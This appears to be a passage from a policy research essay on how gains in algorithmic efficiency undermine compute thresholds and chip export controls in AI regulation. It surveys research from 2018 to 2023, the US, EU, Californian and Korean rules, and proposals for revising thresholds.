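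Whittlestone and Clark's first suggestion would yield a halving time if officials repeated it every year for the same capability. They had other uses in mind, such as deciding how much money academic researchers needed and comparing countries. They gave the example of compute for some projects becoming ten to a hundred times more expensive, in which case governments should make sure that some researchers could still afford it. They did not discuss what would happen to the early-warning system if a dangerous capability came to require less compute. A government that kept watching only the largest users of compute would still see frontier development but would miss smaller developers who reached the same capability later.

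They mentioned computational efficiency itself only as a measure governments might use to rank AI products by environmental impact, like the energy labels on household appliances. They cited the 2018 analysis of growing compute but not the 2020 measurement of efficiency, although they thanked Hernandez, who had worked on both, for comments. Their paper proposes no compute threshold.

In 2026 Barnett was still urging governments to get better information by making AI developers report their models' capabilities and their stocks of hardware.

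### Effective compute in 2021

Lennart Heim, who later defended compute thresholds with Koessler, discussed both algorithms and compute governance in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), a four-part series on a web forum. In the third part, Heim argued that compute was easier to govern than talent, ideas or data. Heim also saw more agreement on restricting compute for less cautious developers than on other goals in AI governance. In a footnote, Heim considered it somewhat likely that governments would tighten export limits on AI hardware and might, within decades, classify it as a weapon.

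The same part names prices, spending and algorithmic improvements as the main influences on effective compute. Written as a formula, this is roughly

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic gain

A restriction on chips affects the first two terms but not the third, which can keep growing. At the ImageNet rate, a developer with a fixed supply of compute would still have about 13 times as much effective compute after five years. The formula therefore implies the efficiency objection, but Heim did not draw that conclusion or discuss a numerical threshold.

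Heim did write about what stronger algorithmic progress would mean for research funding. He predicted in the post that publicly funded AI groups would have to spend much more of their budgets on computing, as physicists do on particle accelerators, or fall behind. When a reader asked how certain this was, Heim held to the prediction but said that evidence of algorithmic innovation being "a stronger or the significant driver" would be a reason to reconsider. His reply was about budgets, not chip controls, but the same evidence would bear on both. If good ideas can make up for a shortage of compute, universities have less need of expensive hardware, and governments achieve less by denying it to others.

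Given the uncertainty, Heim called for larger datasets and for experiments to measure efficiency, and expected the results to inform compute governance. Few papers had studied trends in compute or algorithmic efficiency, and developers rarely published the total compute behind their models, which made efficiency hard to estimate. Of the seven texts, Heim's most clearly connects measuring algorithmic efficiency to governing compute, though it does not propose a rule for making adjustments.

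### The answers side by side

In these texts' passages on compute and efficiency, the researchers never state that a numerical threshold on training would go out of date. This is weak evidence that they overlooked the problem, because hardly anyone was proposing such a threshold. The texts are also not independent. Dafoe and Anderljung each contributed to two of them, Avin's ideas appear in two, and Heim took the case for governing compute partly from Anderljung and Carlier. The table records only what the researchers wrote, not what a reader can now infer from it.

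| Text | Mentions efficiency gains? | Treats them as a problem for controlling compute? | Says a numerical threshold would go out of date? | Offers a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang, 2018 | Yes, as a possible result of learning from fewer examples | Yes | No | Only that policy should allow for changed assumptions |
| Dafoe, 2018 | Yes, as sudden breakthroughs | No | No | No, but proposes models of AI progress |
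| Tucker and colleagues, 2020 | Yes, mainly for data | No | No | No, but suggests studying compute and algorithms |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2020, chapter on hardware | No | No | No | No, but wants standard measurements of compute |
| Anderljung and Carlier, 2021, section on compute | No | No, but warns that small amounts of compute might do great harm | No | No |
| Whittlestone and Clark, 2021 | Only for ranking products by environmental impact | No | No | No, but wants governments to track compute for each capability |
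| Heim, 2021, third part | Yes, as part of effective compute | No | No | Only more measurement, to inform compute governance |

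## Governance research in 2022 and the remedies available by its end

In January 2022, two researchers at a Georgetown University think tank asked how long AI developers could keep buying more compute (Lohn and Musser, 2022). Their paper, *AI and Compute*, estimated the cost of continuing a trend that OpenAI had measured under the same title, in which the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. At Google's cloud prices, the run that the trend predicted for the end of 2021 would have cost more than $450 million. By June 2026, a single run would have cost more than annual US GDP. Even if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, that point would be delayed only until May 2027.

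Besides money, the supply of chips and the need to split models across them were obstacles. By the end of 2025, a training run that followed the trend line would have needed every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. The largest models also no longer fit on a single chip. Each copy of Megatron-Turing, a language model from Microsoft and Nvidia, occupied 280 chips, and chips that share a model lose time passing results to one another.

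Lohn and Musser were right that this trend could not last. Extrapolating it to the end of 2021 gives a training run of about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Gopher, which DeepMind announced that December, used about 6 × 10²³. Training compute still kept growing quickly, doubling about every six months by later estimates.

They expected progress to depend more on algorithms, though they doubted that algorithms could make up the whole loss, because efficiency had improved far less than compute had grown. They also expected more work tailored to particular problems. Their example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which trained for a few weeks on 16 of Google's chips and probably cost tens of thousands of dollars.

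They recommended promoting AI by training and recruiting more researchers and giving vetted outsiders access to large models. They did not discuss limiting AI through compute, but their forecast affects how well compute thresholds would work. While the largest training runs grow quickly, more models cross a fixed threshold each year, even though the compute needed for any given capability is falling. If that growth stalled, fewer models would cross the threshold, and better algorithms would let developers reach more existing capabilities while staying below it. A threshold meant for language models can also miss important systems that use far less compute, such as AlphaFold.

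### Training on ordinary processors

Kirchner (2022), in *Compute governance*, a LessWrong post of 26 March, considered a different way algorithms could weaken control over hardware. Proposals for governing compute assumed that advanced AI needs specialised chips, which only a few companies make. If a new algorithm let developers train large models on ordinary processors, which are in every computer and can be bought second-hand, controls on specialised chips would achieve much less.

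A research group had recently published such an algorithm, called SLIDE. For a given input, many units in a neural network stay inactive. The usual training method calculates all of them anyway, because specialised chips are very good at large blocks of identical arithmetic. SLIDE uses hashing, a fast-search technique, to predict which units will be active, and calculates only those. On one task, it trained a network 3.5 times faster on an ordinary 44-core processor than the usual method did on an Nvidia V100, a specialised chip. A later version was up to seven times faster.

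Kirchner thought that ordinary processors would probably not replace specialised chips. Few developers had adopted SLIDE, whereas the Transformer had spread through almost all of AI within three years. SLIDE works only if most of a network's units are inactive, which varies between kinds of network, and it was unclear whether SLIDE would work on very large systems. The doubts were justified, as developers still train the largest models on specialised chips.

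The post's general point has held up better. Kirchner cited Hernandez and Brown's 2020 measurement and warned against focusing on hardware just because it is easier to govern. Kirchner argued that any proposal should account for algorithmic efficiency and for how hardware and software interact. None of the seven texts from 2018 to 2021 had connected the measurement to compute governance so directly. But Kirchner did not mention a numerical threshold or suggest how a rule could adapt.

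### Why GPT-3 became cheaper to copy

A fall in the cost of training is easy to mistake for a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study completed in December 2022, contains a good example. Cottier estimated that the final training run of GPT-3 cost OpenAI $12 million in 2020. Two years later, Meta trained OPT-175B, a deliberate copy with about the same performance, for an estimated $1.7 million, or about one-seventh as much.

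Very little of that fall came from needing fewer operations. OPT-175B has as many parameters as GPT-3 and trained on a similar amount of text, so it needed similar training compute. Cottier attributed the saving mainly to better chips, because OpenAI had used V100s and Meta used the newer A100, which can be up to six times as efficient at a similar rental price. That figure is probably too high for this case. Lohn and Musser estimated that Nvidia's newer chips sped up training two to three times, mostly through less precise arithmetic. They found that at full 32-bit precision the A100 performed only 5 percent more operations per dollar. Some of the remaining saving may come from better software, which keeps chips busy more of the time. Error in the estimates may also explain some of it, since Cottier's 90 percent interval for GPT-3 ran from $5 million to $33 million.

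None of these causes would have affected a threshold set in FLOP. If a government had set a threshold in 2020 at GPT-3's training compute, OPT-175B would still have been at about that level, even though it cost a seventh as much to train.

Cottier estimated the algorithmic gain separately, using the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had published with Chinchilla in March 2022:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

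GPT-3 has a predicted loss, or prediction error, of about 2.00. Cottier looked for the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) that would reach the same loss with the least compute. The best combination was 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens, which would take 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third of the 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3.

That solution uses 78 tokens per parameter, far more than the usual rule of 20, but the same formula gives a similar result at 20, about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The assumption that two models with equal loss are equally capable is less secure, and Cottier acknowledged that they may differ on particular tasks. If the estimate is right, this finding alone, published 22 months after GPT-3, was equivalent to halving the required compute every 14 months.

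Cottier also estimated the access effect. About ten organisations had built models like GPT-3 by August 2022. A threefold cut in compute might bring such a model within reach of ten times as many, or 100 more over the next two years. Cottier reduced this to 20 because skilled engineers were scarce. Both numbers are guesses, but they illustrate that the number of developers who can reach a capability depends on more than the compute it requires.

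Even so, the study concluded that compute had been the main obstacle to copying GPT-3 and was the input most worth governing.

### The objection in its strong form

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated the strong conclusion almost in full in the essay *AGI Ruin* (June 2022). Yudkowsky argued that the world could not simply decide against building dangerous AI, because graphics chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. Two years after the leading developer could build a system able to destroy the world, about five others would be able to as well, followed by weaker and weaker groups using an ever smaller share of the world's computing power. If all the powerful developers held back, they would only delay the outcome, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere.

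Yudkowsky was arguing against relying on restraint by leading developers and did not mention compute thresholds, but his argument applies directly to such thresholds. By the same argument, governing hardware alone cannot be a permanent solution if software keeps improving.

The figure of five developers in two years was a guess. GPT-3's capability spread somewhat faster, to about ten organisations in 27 months. But Cottier was 85 percent confident that every publicly known model of this kind came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one. In its first two years, the capability had spread only to other strong organisations, not yet to the weak ones Yudkowsky feared most.

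In December, Katja Grace, who had studied algorithmic progress in six fields nine years earlier, published the essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. Grace thought people worried about AI had been too quick to dismiss slowing it down, and listed many ways to do it. One was to reduce the compute available for AI, for example by regulating the production and trade of chips. Another was to change scientific publishing so that research results spread less. These two measures would affect both halves of Yudkowsky's condition, though Grace did not present them as an answer to efficiency gains.

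### The chip controls of October 2022

By then the United States had put large-scale limits on AI hardware into force. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department began to require licences for exports of the most advanced chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it reached both of two limits:

- **Processing:** trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.
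- **Communication:** the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

The A100 was just above the processing limit. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 312 × 16 is 4,992. Multiplying by the number of bits avoided a flaw in the old MTOPS formula, which gave too much weight to low-precision operations. The A100's links to other chips run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The communication limit was easier to get round. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with the same processing speed and links of 400 gigabytes per second.

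The department also restricted exports for supercomputers in China that could perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. Other parts of the rule covered equipment for making advanced chips.

Like the export limits of the 1990s, all of these limits are based on hardware speed. An A100 has the same rating whatever program it runs, so better algorithms let a buyer do more with the chips that remain available without changing which chips need a licence.

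The V100s that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 were well below both limits, with a processing score of about 2,000. The table shows how long 1,000 chips of each kind, running at 30 percent of their peak speed, would take to train a model as good as GPT-3. It uses Cottier's estimate for the newer method.

| Chips | Method of 2020, 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | Method of 2022, 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 A100s, export restricted | 38 days | 13 days |
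| 1,000 V100s, export unrestricted | 96 days | 32 days |

With the newer method, the unrestricted chips finish sooner than the restricted ones would have with the older method. If the controls were meant to keep a Chinese developer from training a model as good as GPT-3, the method in one research paper would have offset the whole difference between the two chips.

But a developer with A100s can read the same paper and finish in 13 days, so it is still two and a half times as fast. How much efficiency gains weaken the controls therefore depends on what the controls are for. The department wanted to hinder specific uses, such as weapons design and surveillance, which become possible at some fixed level of capability, and better algorithms undermine that aim. The month before, however, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the US should keep as large a lead as possible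 in advanced chips instead of staying only a couple of generations ahead. Better algorithms weaken a lead less, as long as both sides have them.

Lowering the limits to cover slower chips would restore some of the lost effect by restricting future sales, but it would not affect chips already in Chinese data centres, which better algorithms make more useful every year.

### Proposals for public computing

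Meanwhile, two governments were planning to provide compute. The US was designing a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing time, and the UK was holding a Future of Compute Review. Researchers used both consultations to suggest conditions on access to the compute.

In June 2022, Heim and Anderljung's *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* recommended that the American programme impose more checks on projects that received more compute. Small projects might only have to describe their purpose, sign a code of conduct and accept spot checks, while large ones might face an extended review, outside audits and exercises in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

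They expected the boundaries between these tiers to be hard to set. As a starting point, they suggested a fraction of the compute used in the final training runs of the best current systems, probably measured in FLOP. The fraction could apply separately to each field, because the leading protein-folding models take far less compute than leading language models. This was close to a training compute threshold, but they gave no figure, and it would have applied only to users of the public programme.

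In August, Heim and Anderljung (2022) made a similar proposal in *Future of Compute Review*, their submission to the British review. They added that regulation in general should begin to scale with the capabilities of AI systems over the coming decades. They expected training compute to become an important factor in setting regulatory burdens because it is a useful proxy for performance.

In *Future of compute review*, their evidence to the same review, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2022) went beyond public computing and proposed that the government monitor and govern AI development as a whole, in tiers based on compute. Jack Clark, one of the group, and Whittlestone had argued a year earlier that governments should measure AI themselves. In a follow-up statement, *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2023) refer readers to the 2022 evidence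 for details of a duty to report training runs above a very high threshold.

In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (2022), Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane argued that academics would increasingly need to study large models that companies would not let them download. They proposed that the American programme host such models, or pay for access to them, through an interface that lets researchers send queries without getting a copy. The host could watch for misuse and block certain requests. This would also be cheap, since about $9.5 million, roughly the cost of training Gopher, could give every doctoral student in AI in the US five times the compute needed for a typical study of bias in a language model.

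### Comparing the remedies

By the end of 2022, researchers had described most of the tools a government might use against the efficiency problem, but usually for other reasons.

| Remedy | Who proposed it before 2023 | Meant as an answer to efficiency gains? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring efficiency publicly | Hernandez and Brown in 2020; Heim in 2021 | Partly, to inform forecasts and policy |
| Limiting the spread of algorithmic insights | Rethink Priorities; Grace | Partly, in the Rethink Priorities study |
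| Controlled access to compute | Heim and Anderljung | No |
| Controlled access to trained models | Anderljung and colleagues | No |
| Capability triggers | No full proposal found | – |
| A threshold relative to the largest runs | Heim and Anderljung, for public computing only | No |
| Revising a fixed threshold on a schedule | None found for training compute; Goodman and colleagues in 1995 for exported computers | Mainly an answer to faster hardware |

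Public measurement is the least demanding of these remedies. A government could fix a set of tests and record every year the least compute that achieves each score. This would not restrict anyone, and it would make most of the other remedies work better. But it relies on published methods. OpenAI's list of efficiency records lasted only weeks, and a company with a better private method has little reason to submit it.

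Limiting the spread of insights would slow the fall in required compute for everyone except the developer who made the discovery. Cottier suggested private talks in which leading companies would agree to publish less, along with better protection against theft. Cottier estimated a 20 percent chance, with an interval from 1 to 50 percent, that such talks would lead the companies to withhold one more insight a year as important as the Chinchilla result. Of the 2022 proposals, this came closest to answering the efficiency objection. Cottier wrote that control over insights would matter more if compute became less of an obstacle, but that limiting the spread of AI would then be harder overall.

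Secrecy also makes efficiency gains harder to measure. If DeepMind had kept the Chinchilla result to itself, other developers would still have needed about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to match GPT-3, and a threshold slightly below that would have continued to cover them. DeepMind could have matched GPT-3 with a third of that compute and avoided the rule, and regulators would have had no public evidence that the threshold was too high. Withholding insights also works only until someone else discovers them. Cottier thought that, without publication, another developer would have discovered GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind them within about six months.

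Controlled access to compute can adapt well because the provider can change its conditions at any time. A public programme could require more safeguards at a given level of compute as methods improve. But such a programme has power only over its own users, and Heim and Anderljung noted that private companies had trained every record-setting system since 2016. To reach those companies, a government would need rules for commercial cloud providers or for all large training runs.

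Controlled access has a different limit, because it prevents misuse of a model only until outsiders can get an equivalent one. Efficiency gains shorten that time. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an interface from June 2020, and by May 2022 hundreds or thousands of researchers could apply to download Meta's comparable OPT-175B. In that case, cheaper hardware and Meta's decision to share the model mattered more than better algorithms, but a threefold cut in compute makes equivalent models even easier to produce.

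A capability trigger avoids the efficiency problem because it applies to what a model can do, regardless of how much compute its developer used. It would also cover specialised systems that any threshold designed for large language models would miss, such as the drug-discovery program described in Heim and Anderljung's August submission. Its creators had redirected it to search for toxic molecules, and it proposed several that it predicted to be more toxic than known chemical weapons.

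Their call for rules that scale with capabilities came close to a trigger, but they meant to use compute as the proxy. Grace's list also came close, with a proposal that researchers agree in advance on precautions, such as closer vetting or a pause in a line of work, for well-defined future situations. Neither proposal specified a test that would bring a legal duty into force. Such tests can be run only once a model exists, and testers may not know what to look for. Heim and Anderljung observed in June that it is hard to predict which tasks a general model will do well. A regulator would also have to choose which models to test from among thousands, the problem that compute thresholds are supposed to solve.

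A threshold tied to the largest training runs can keep regulators' attention on the leading developers, but it stops covering a given capability sooner than a fixed threshold does. If Heim and Anderljung's fraction had been one-tenth and had applied to all developers, the threshold in June 2022 would have been about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the compute used for Google's PaLM, the largest known run. That was just low enough to cover GPT-3. If the compute used in the largest runs then doubled every six months, the threshold would have reached 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years later. At the ImageNet rate, matching GPT-3 would by then have taken about 4 × 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold.

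The most direct remedy is to lower the threshold regularly. A regulator would estimate the halving time h in months and multiply the threshold by 2^(−12/h) each year. But h is hard to choose. Across Erdil and Besiroglu's interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months, the right annual cut could have been anywhere from 28 to 90 percent. Even a well-chosen schedule would miss sudden gains. The Chinchilla result reduced the compute needed to match GPT-3 by two-thirds on the day it appeared, and a regulator who had just finished an annual review would have had an outdated threshold for almost a year.

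None of the 2022 texts discussed here proposes a training-compute threshold with a built-in requirement to adjust it for better algorithms. A brief search for an earlier proposal also found none. It consisted of a few web searches centred on the American and British consultations, and covered Heim and Anderljung's submissions and the abstract of *Future of compute review*, but not research preprints, so a proposal from before 2023 may well exist. The idea later entered law in the EU's AI Act, which, as Heim and Koessler note, provides for changes to its threshold in response to algorithmic improvements.

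## Compute thresholds in law and their revision, 2023 to 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a March essay for *Time* magazine, urged governments to shut down the largest clusters of AI chips and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model. He said they should then move the cap "downward over the coming years" to compensate for more efficient training, the kind of adjustment that the 2022 texts had left out.

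Nine months earlier, in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had argued that restraint by leading developers would only delay disaster while hardware and software kept improving. Lowering the compute ceiling over time addresses the software improvements, at least until a dangerous model needs too little compute for anyone to monitor. Yudkowsky did not say where the ceiling should start or how fast it should fall. He wanted to stop everyone from building a technology he expected to kill everyone, so he had no reason to worry about how many developers the ceiling would restrict.

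Enforcing a ceiling also requires inspectors who can tell whether a developer has exceeded it. In the same month, Yonadav Shavit published *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposed a design for such inspections. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and developers would keep records that inspectors could use to check how the model was trained.

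Under a scheme of this kind, a lower ceiling costs more to enforce. If a forbidden run uses k of a country's N chips, and inspectors examine s chips at random, their chance of finding it is

1 − (1 − k/N)^s

In a country with a million AI chips, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding a run on 1,000 chips. If better algorithms let the developer do the same work with 100 chips, the inspectors need about 30,000 checks.

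*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung, Shavit and 22 others, points to a different reason for changing the threshold. The paper is concerned with models more capable than any before them, which may have dangerous abilities that nobody predicted. That concern implies a threshold close to the largest training runs, which has to rise as those runs grow, whereas Yudkowsky's ceiling could only fall.

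### How long the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, took the access and performance effects that Tucker and colleagues had described for data and applied them to compute. They measured efficiency in money, so their model combines better algorithms with cheaper chips:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is the amount a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts that money into operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance p. Both conversions improve over time. For example, the cost of training an ImageNet classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

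Pilz and colleagues follow three developers: a company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with some dangerous capability. As efficiency rises, the big spender becomes able to train one first, the smaller company some time later, and the individual last. By then, the big spender has a better model.

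They conclude that governments can deal with the most severe risks by overseeing the largest users of compute, "at least for a time". They call the interval between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or careless people the critical period. During this period, a government could require the leading developers to share what they know, tighten controls on laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA, or have the leading developers use their better models to build defences against the weaker models that will follow.

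The model contains no estimate of how long this period lasts, but one follows from it. If the cost of a given performance halves every h months, and the leader spends R times as much as a follower, the follower is behind by

h × log₂(R)

Pilz and colleagues cite a halving of the compute required for a given capability every nine months, from Erdil and Besiroglu, and a doubling of compute per dollar about every two years. Together these halve the cost every six and a half months. The time a smaller developer needs to catch up then depends on the ratio of the two budgets, regardless of how difficult the capability is. A developer with $5 million would match a $100 million training run 28 months later, and someone with $10,000 would match it after about seven years.

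A threshold in FLOP would capture only part of this fall in cost. Suppose the $100 million run took 10²⁶ FLOP. After 28 months, better algorithms have cut the requirement about ninefold, to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and cheaper chips account for the rest of the savings. With a reporting threshold just under 10²⁶ FLOP, the government would learn of the leader's model but not the follower's. That may be good enough if the government has used the 28 months well, but otherwise it is close to useless.

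The paper gives several reasons the critical period could be shorter than this. It ends at once if a developer publishes a model's parameters or someone steals them. The leading developers may also not notice what their models can do until many people have access, which would leave much less time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues expect most, but not all, dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models. AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, less than a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and a harmful biological tool that took as little compute would give the biggest spenders no head start.

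The leaders have raised their spending much faster than anyone else and increasingly keep their best algorithms to themselves, both of which lengthen their lead. But a long lead helps only where defence is possible. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, a very good protein model may still fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one.

### The American and European revision clauses

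The United States already had a threshold when their paper appeared. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, along with how they protected it from theft and how it performed when testers tried to make it misbehave. The order set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had considered exempting systems trained solely on biology from his proposed ban, though he would have dropped the exemption if it caused any complication.

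The order let the Secretary of Commerce change these numbers, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary was to define the technical conditions and "thereafter update as needed on a regular basis". The clause gave no criteria for updates, so the Secretary could have raised or lowered the threshold for almost any technical reason. Heim and Koessler thought the Commerce Department should check at least every couple of months whether a change was needed.

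The order's compute thresholds stayed the same until President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold, so for much of the time the order was in force, that threshold applied only to models that did not yet exist.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce any risks to society at large, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act is also more specific about revision, requiring the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware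 efficiency".

Here the efficiency objection is part of the law, but the clause leaves open whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler suspect that the reference to hardware reflects a misunderstanding, since cheaper chips only let more developers afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is, if anything, a reason to raise the threshold.

The Act adds to the difficulty by defining high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced models at any given time, since a law meant to cover the best models of one particular year would have named the year. On their reading, the threshold should rise as the most advanced models improve. The Commission could therefore cite the same article whether it raised or lowered the threshold.

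The Commission can act without a new law by adopting what EU law calls a delegated act. Under *Chapter XI* of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it must first consult experts from every member state, and either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can revoke the power at any time.

The Commission has discussed using this power but has not yet done so. Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist who covers EU technology policy, reported in July that the Commission would brief member states in September on plans for an update. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Experts including the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a way for providers to rebut the presumption of risk. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold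 a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months.

The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, still has the original compute threshold, which a recent package of amendments to the Act did not change. The rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

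Much of the pressure to change the threshold comes from those who want it higher, as with the American export limits of the 1990s. Those limits rose because officials could no longer keep ordinary computers from foreign buyers, a reason that does not apply here. On the standard estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2026 would match one trained with about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2023. By leaving the number unchanged, the Commission has therefore already loosened the limit on capability by the equivalent of about a sixteenfold increase in compute. Raising the threshold tenfold would loosen it further.

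### Thresholds elsewhere

California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, uses the revoked federal order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than that amount, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025). These developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

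No California official can change the state's compute threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definition of a frontier model "so that it applies to foundation models at the frontier". The department must consider whether developers can know in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also consider technological developments in general, but the law does not list algorithmic efficiency as a factor.

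The threshold is meant to track the leading developers. In the law's opening findings, legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be needed. The law therefore leaves the access effect to a later legislature.

New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the final version brings some key definitions into line with California's and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules. Rulemaking may be a quicker way to adapt the law than yearly advice to legislators.

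South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes separate safety requirements for frontier models. The news site AlgeriaTech puts the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, counted across every stage of training, but this figure may be unreliable because the site wrongly says it matches the EU's threshold, which is 10²⁵ FLOP.

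| Rule | Threshold | Position in late 2026 | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for biology | Revoked in January 2025 | The Secretary of Commerce, while it lasted |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Enforceable since August 2026 | The European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | In force | The legislature, with yearly advice from January 2027 |
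| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP, as reported | In force since January 2026 | The government, by decree |

### Lowering the threshold or raising it

Heim and Koessler describe a possible dilemma for any of these governments that revises its threshold because of better algorithms. Lowering the threshold to track a fixed capability would cover more and more developers, while raising it to track the leading developers would let others train models that the regulator once considered dangerous enough to monitor.

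A hypothetical example shows how quickly the two aims diverge. Five leading developers can each train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which models gain a dangerous capability. Another 50 developers can each afford 10²⁴ FLOP, and 500 more can each afford 10²³. The leaders' compute grows fourfold a year. The others spend the same amount each year, so their compute doubles only every 2.1 years, as chips get cheaper. All developers have the same algorithms, which become three times as efficient each year.

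| Year | Compute needed for the capability | Developers who can reach it | Covered if the threshold falls threefold a year | Covered if it stays at 10²⁵ or rises with the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 55 | 55 | 5 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 555 | 555 | 5 |

Under the falling threshold, the regulator has 111 times as many developers to supervise after four years. Under either of the other thresholds, it still has five developers to supervise, while 550 others can train models with the dangerous capability without telling anyone.

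In this example, a fixed threshold and a rising one cover the same developers but different models. By the fourth year, the rising threshold has reached 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 20,000 times what the capability then requires. The leading developers could release a range of smaller models with that capability without any obligations to the regulator. Under the fixed threshold, they could do this only if they kept those models below 10²⁵ FLOP. After about seven years, however, cheaper chips alone bring the 50 middle-sized developers up to the fixed threshold, so it is no longer selective.

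Even a regulator that cares only about danger need not always lower its compute threshold. Heim and Koessler expect a precautionary threshold to rise as regulators learn that some models they had worried about are fairly harmless. The threshold could instead fall if attackers became more numerous or if new capabilities helped attackers more than defenders.

A regulator can postpone the choice by setting a low initial threshold. Heim and Koessler suggest a possible safety margin of about a factor of ten, to allow for better techniques for improving a model after its main training run. They cite estimates that such techniques can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. If the efficiency of the main run triples each year, a tenfold margin lasts 2.1 years. If new post-training techniques add a further factor of five over those 2.1 years, it lasts only about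 15 months.

### Thresholds that move by themselves

Every threshold in the table on current laws is a fixed number that somebody must decide to change. Heim and Koessler describe an alternative in which a formula sets the threshold. The threshold could equal the compute of the largest training run so far, or a tenth of it, and would then rise without a vote or consultation. They would still let regulators override the formula, since it can't account for what people learn about the risks.

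A formula can also make the threshold fall, by linking it to measured efficiency. The most workable version would use one published index for the whole industry:

threshold in year t = original threshold / efficiency gain since the original year

If the index showed a threefold gain each year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years. Developers could still look up the current threshold and compare it with their plans before training, which they could not do if the law required an estimate of each model's own effective compute.

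It is hard to choose what the index should measure. Prediction error improves smoothly as compute grows and is fairly easy to check, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do in the world. Tests of useful or dangerous abilities are more informative, but their scores can jump suddenly and depend on how the tester phrases the questions. Heim and Koessler imagine a standard basket of tests that might one day serve as the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. The threshold would depend heavily on which tests were in the basket. If efficiency rose threefold a year on one set of tests and tenfold on another, the two indexes would give thresholds of 1.1 × 10²⁴ and 10²³ FLOP after two years, and a model trained with an amount of compute between those figures would be covered under only one of them.

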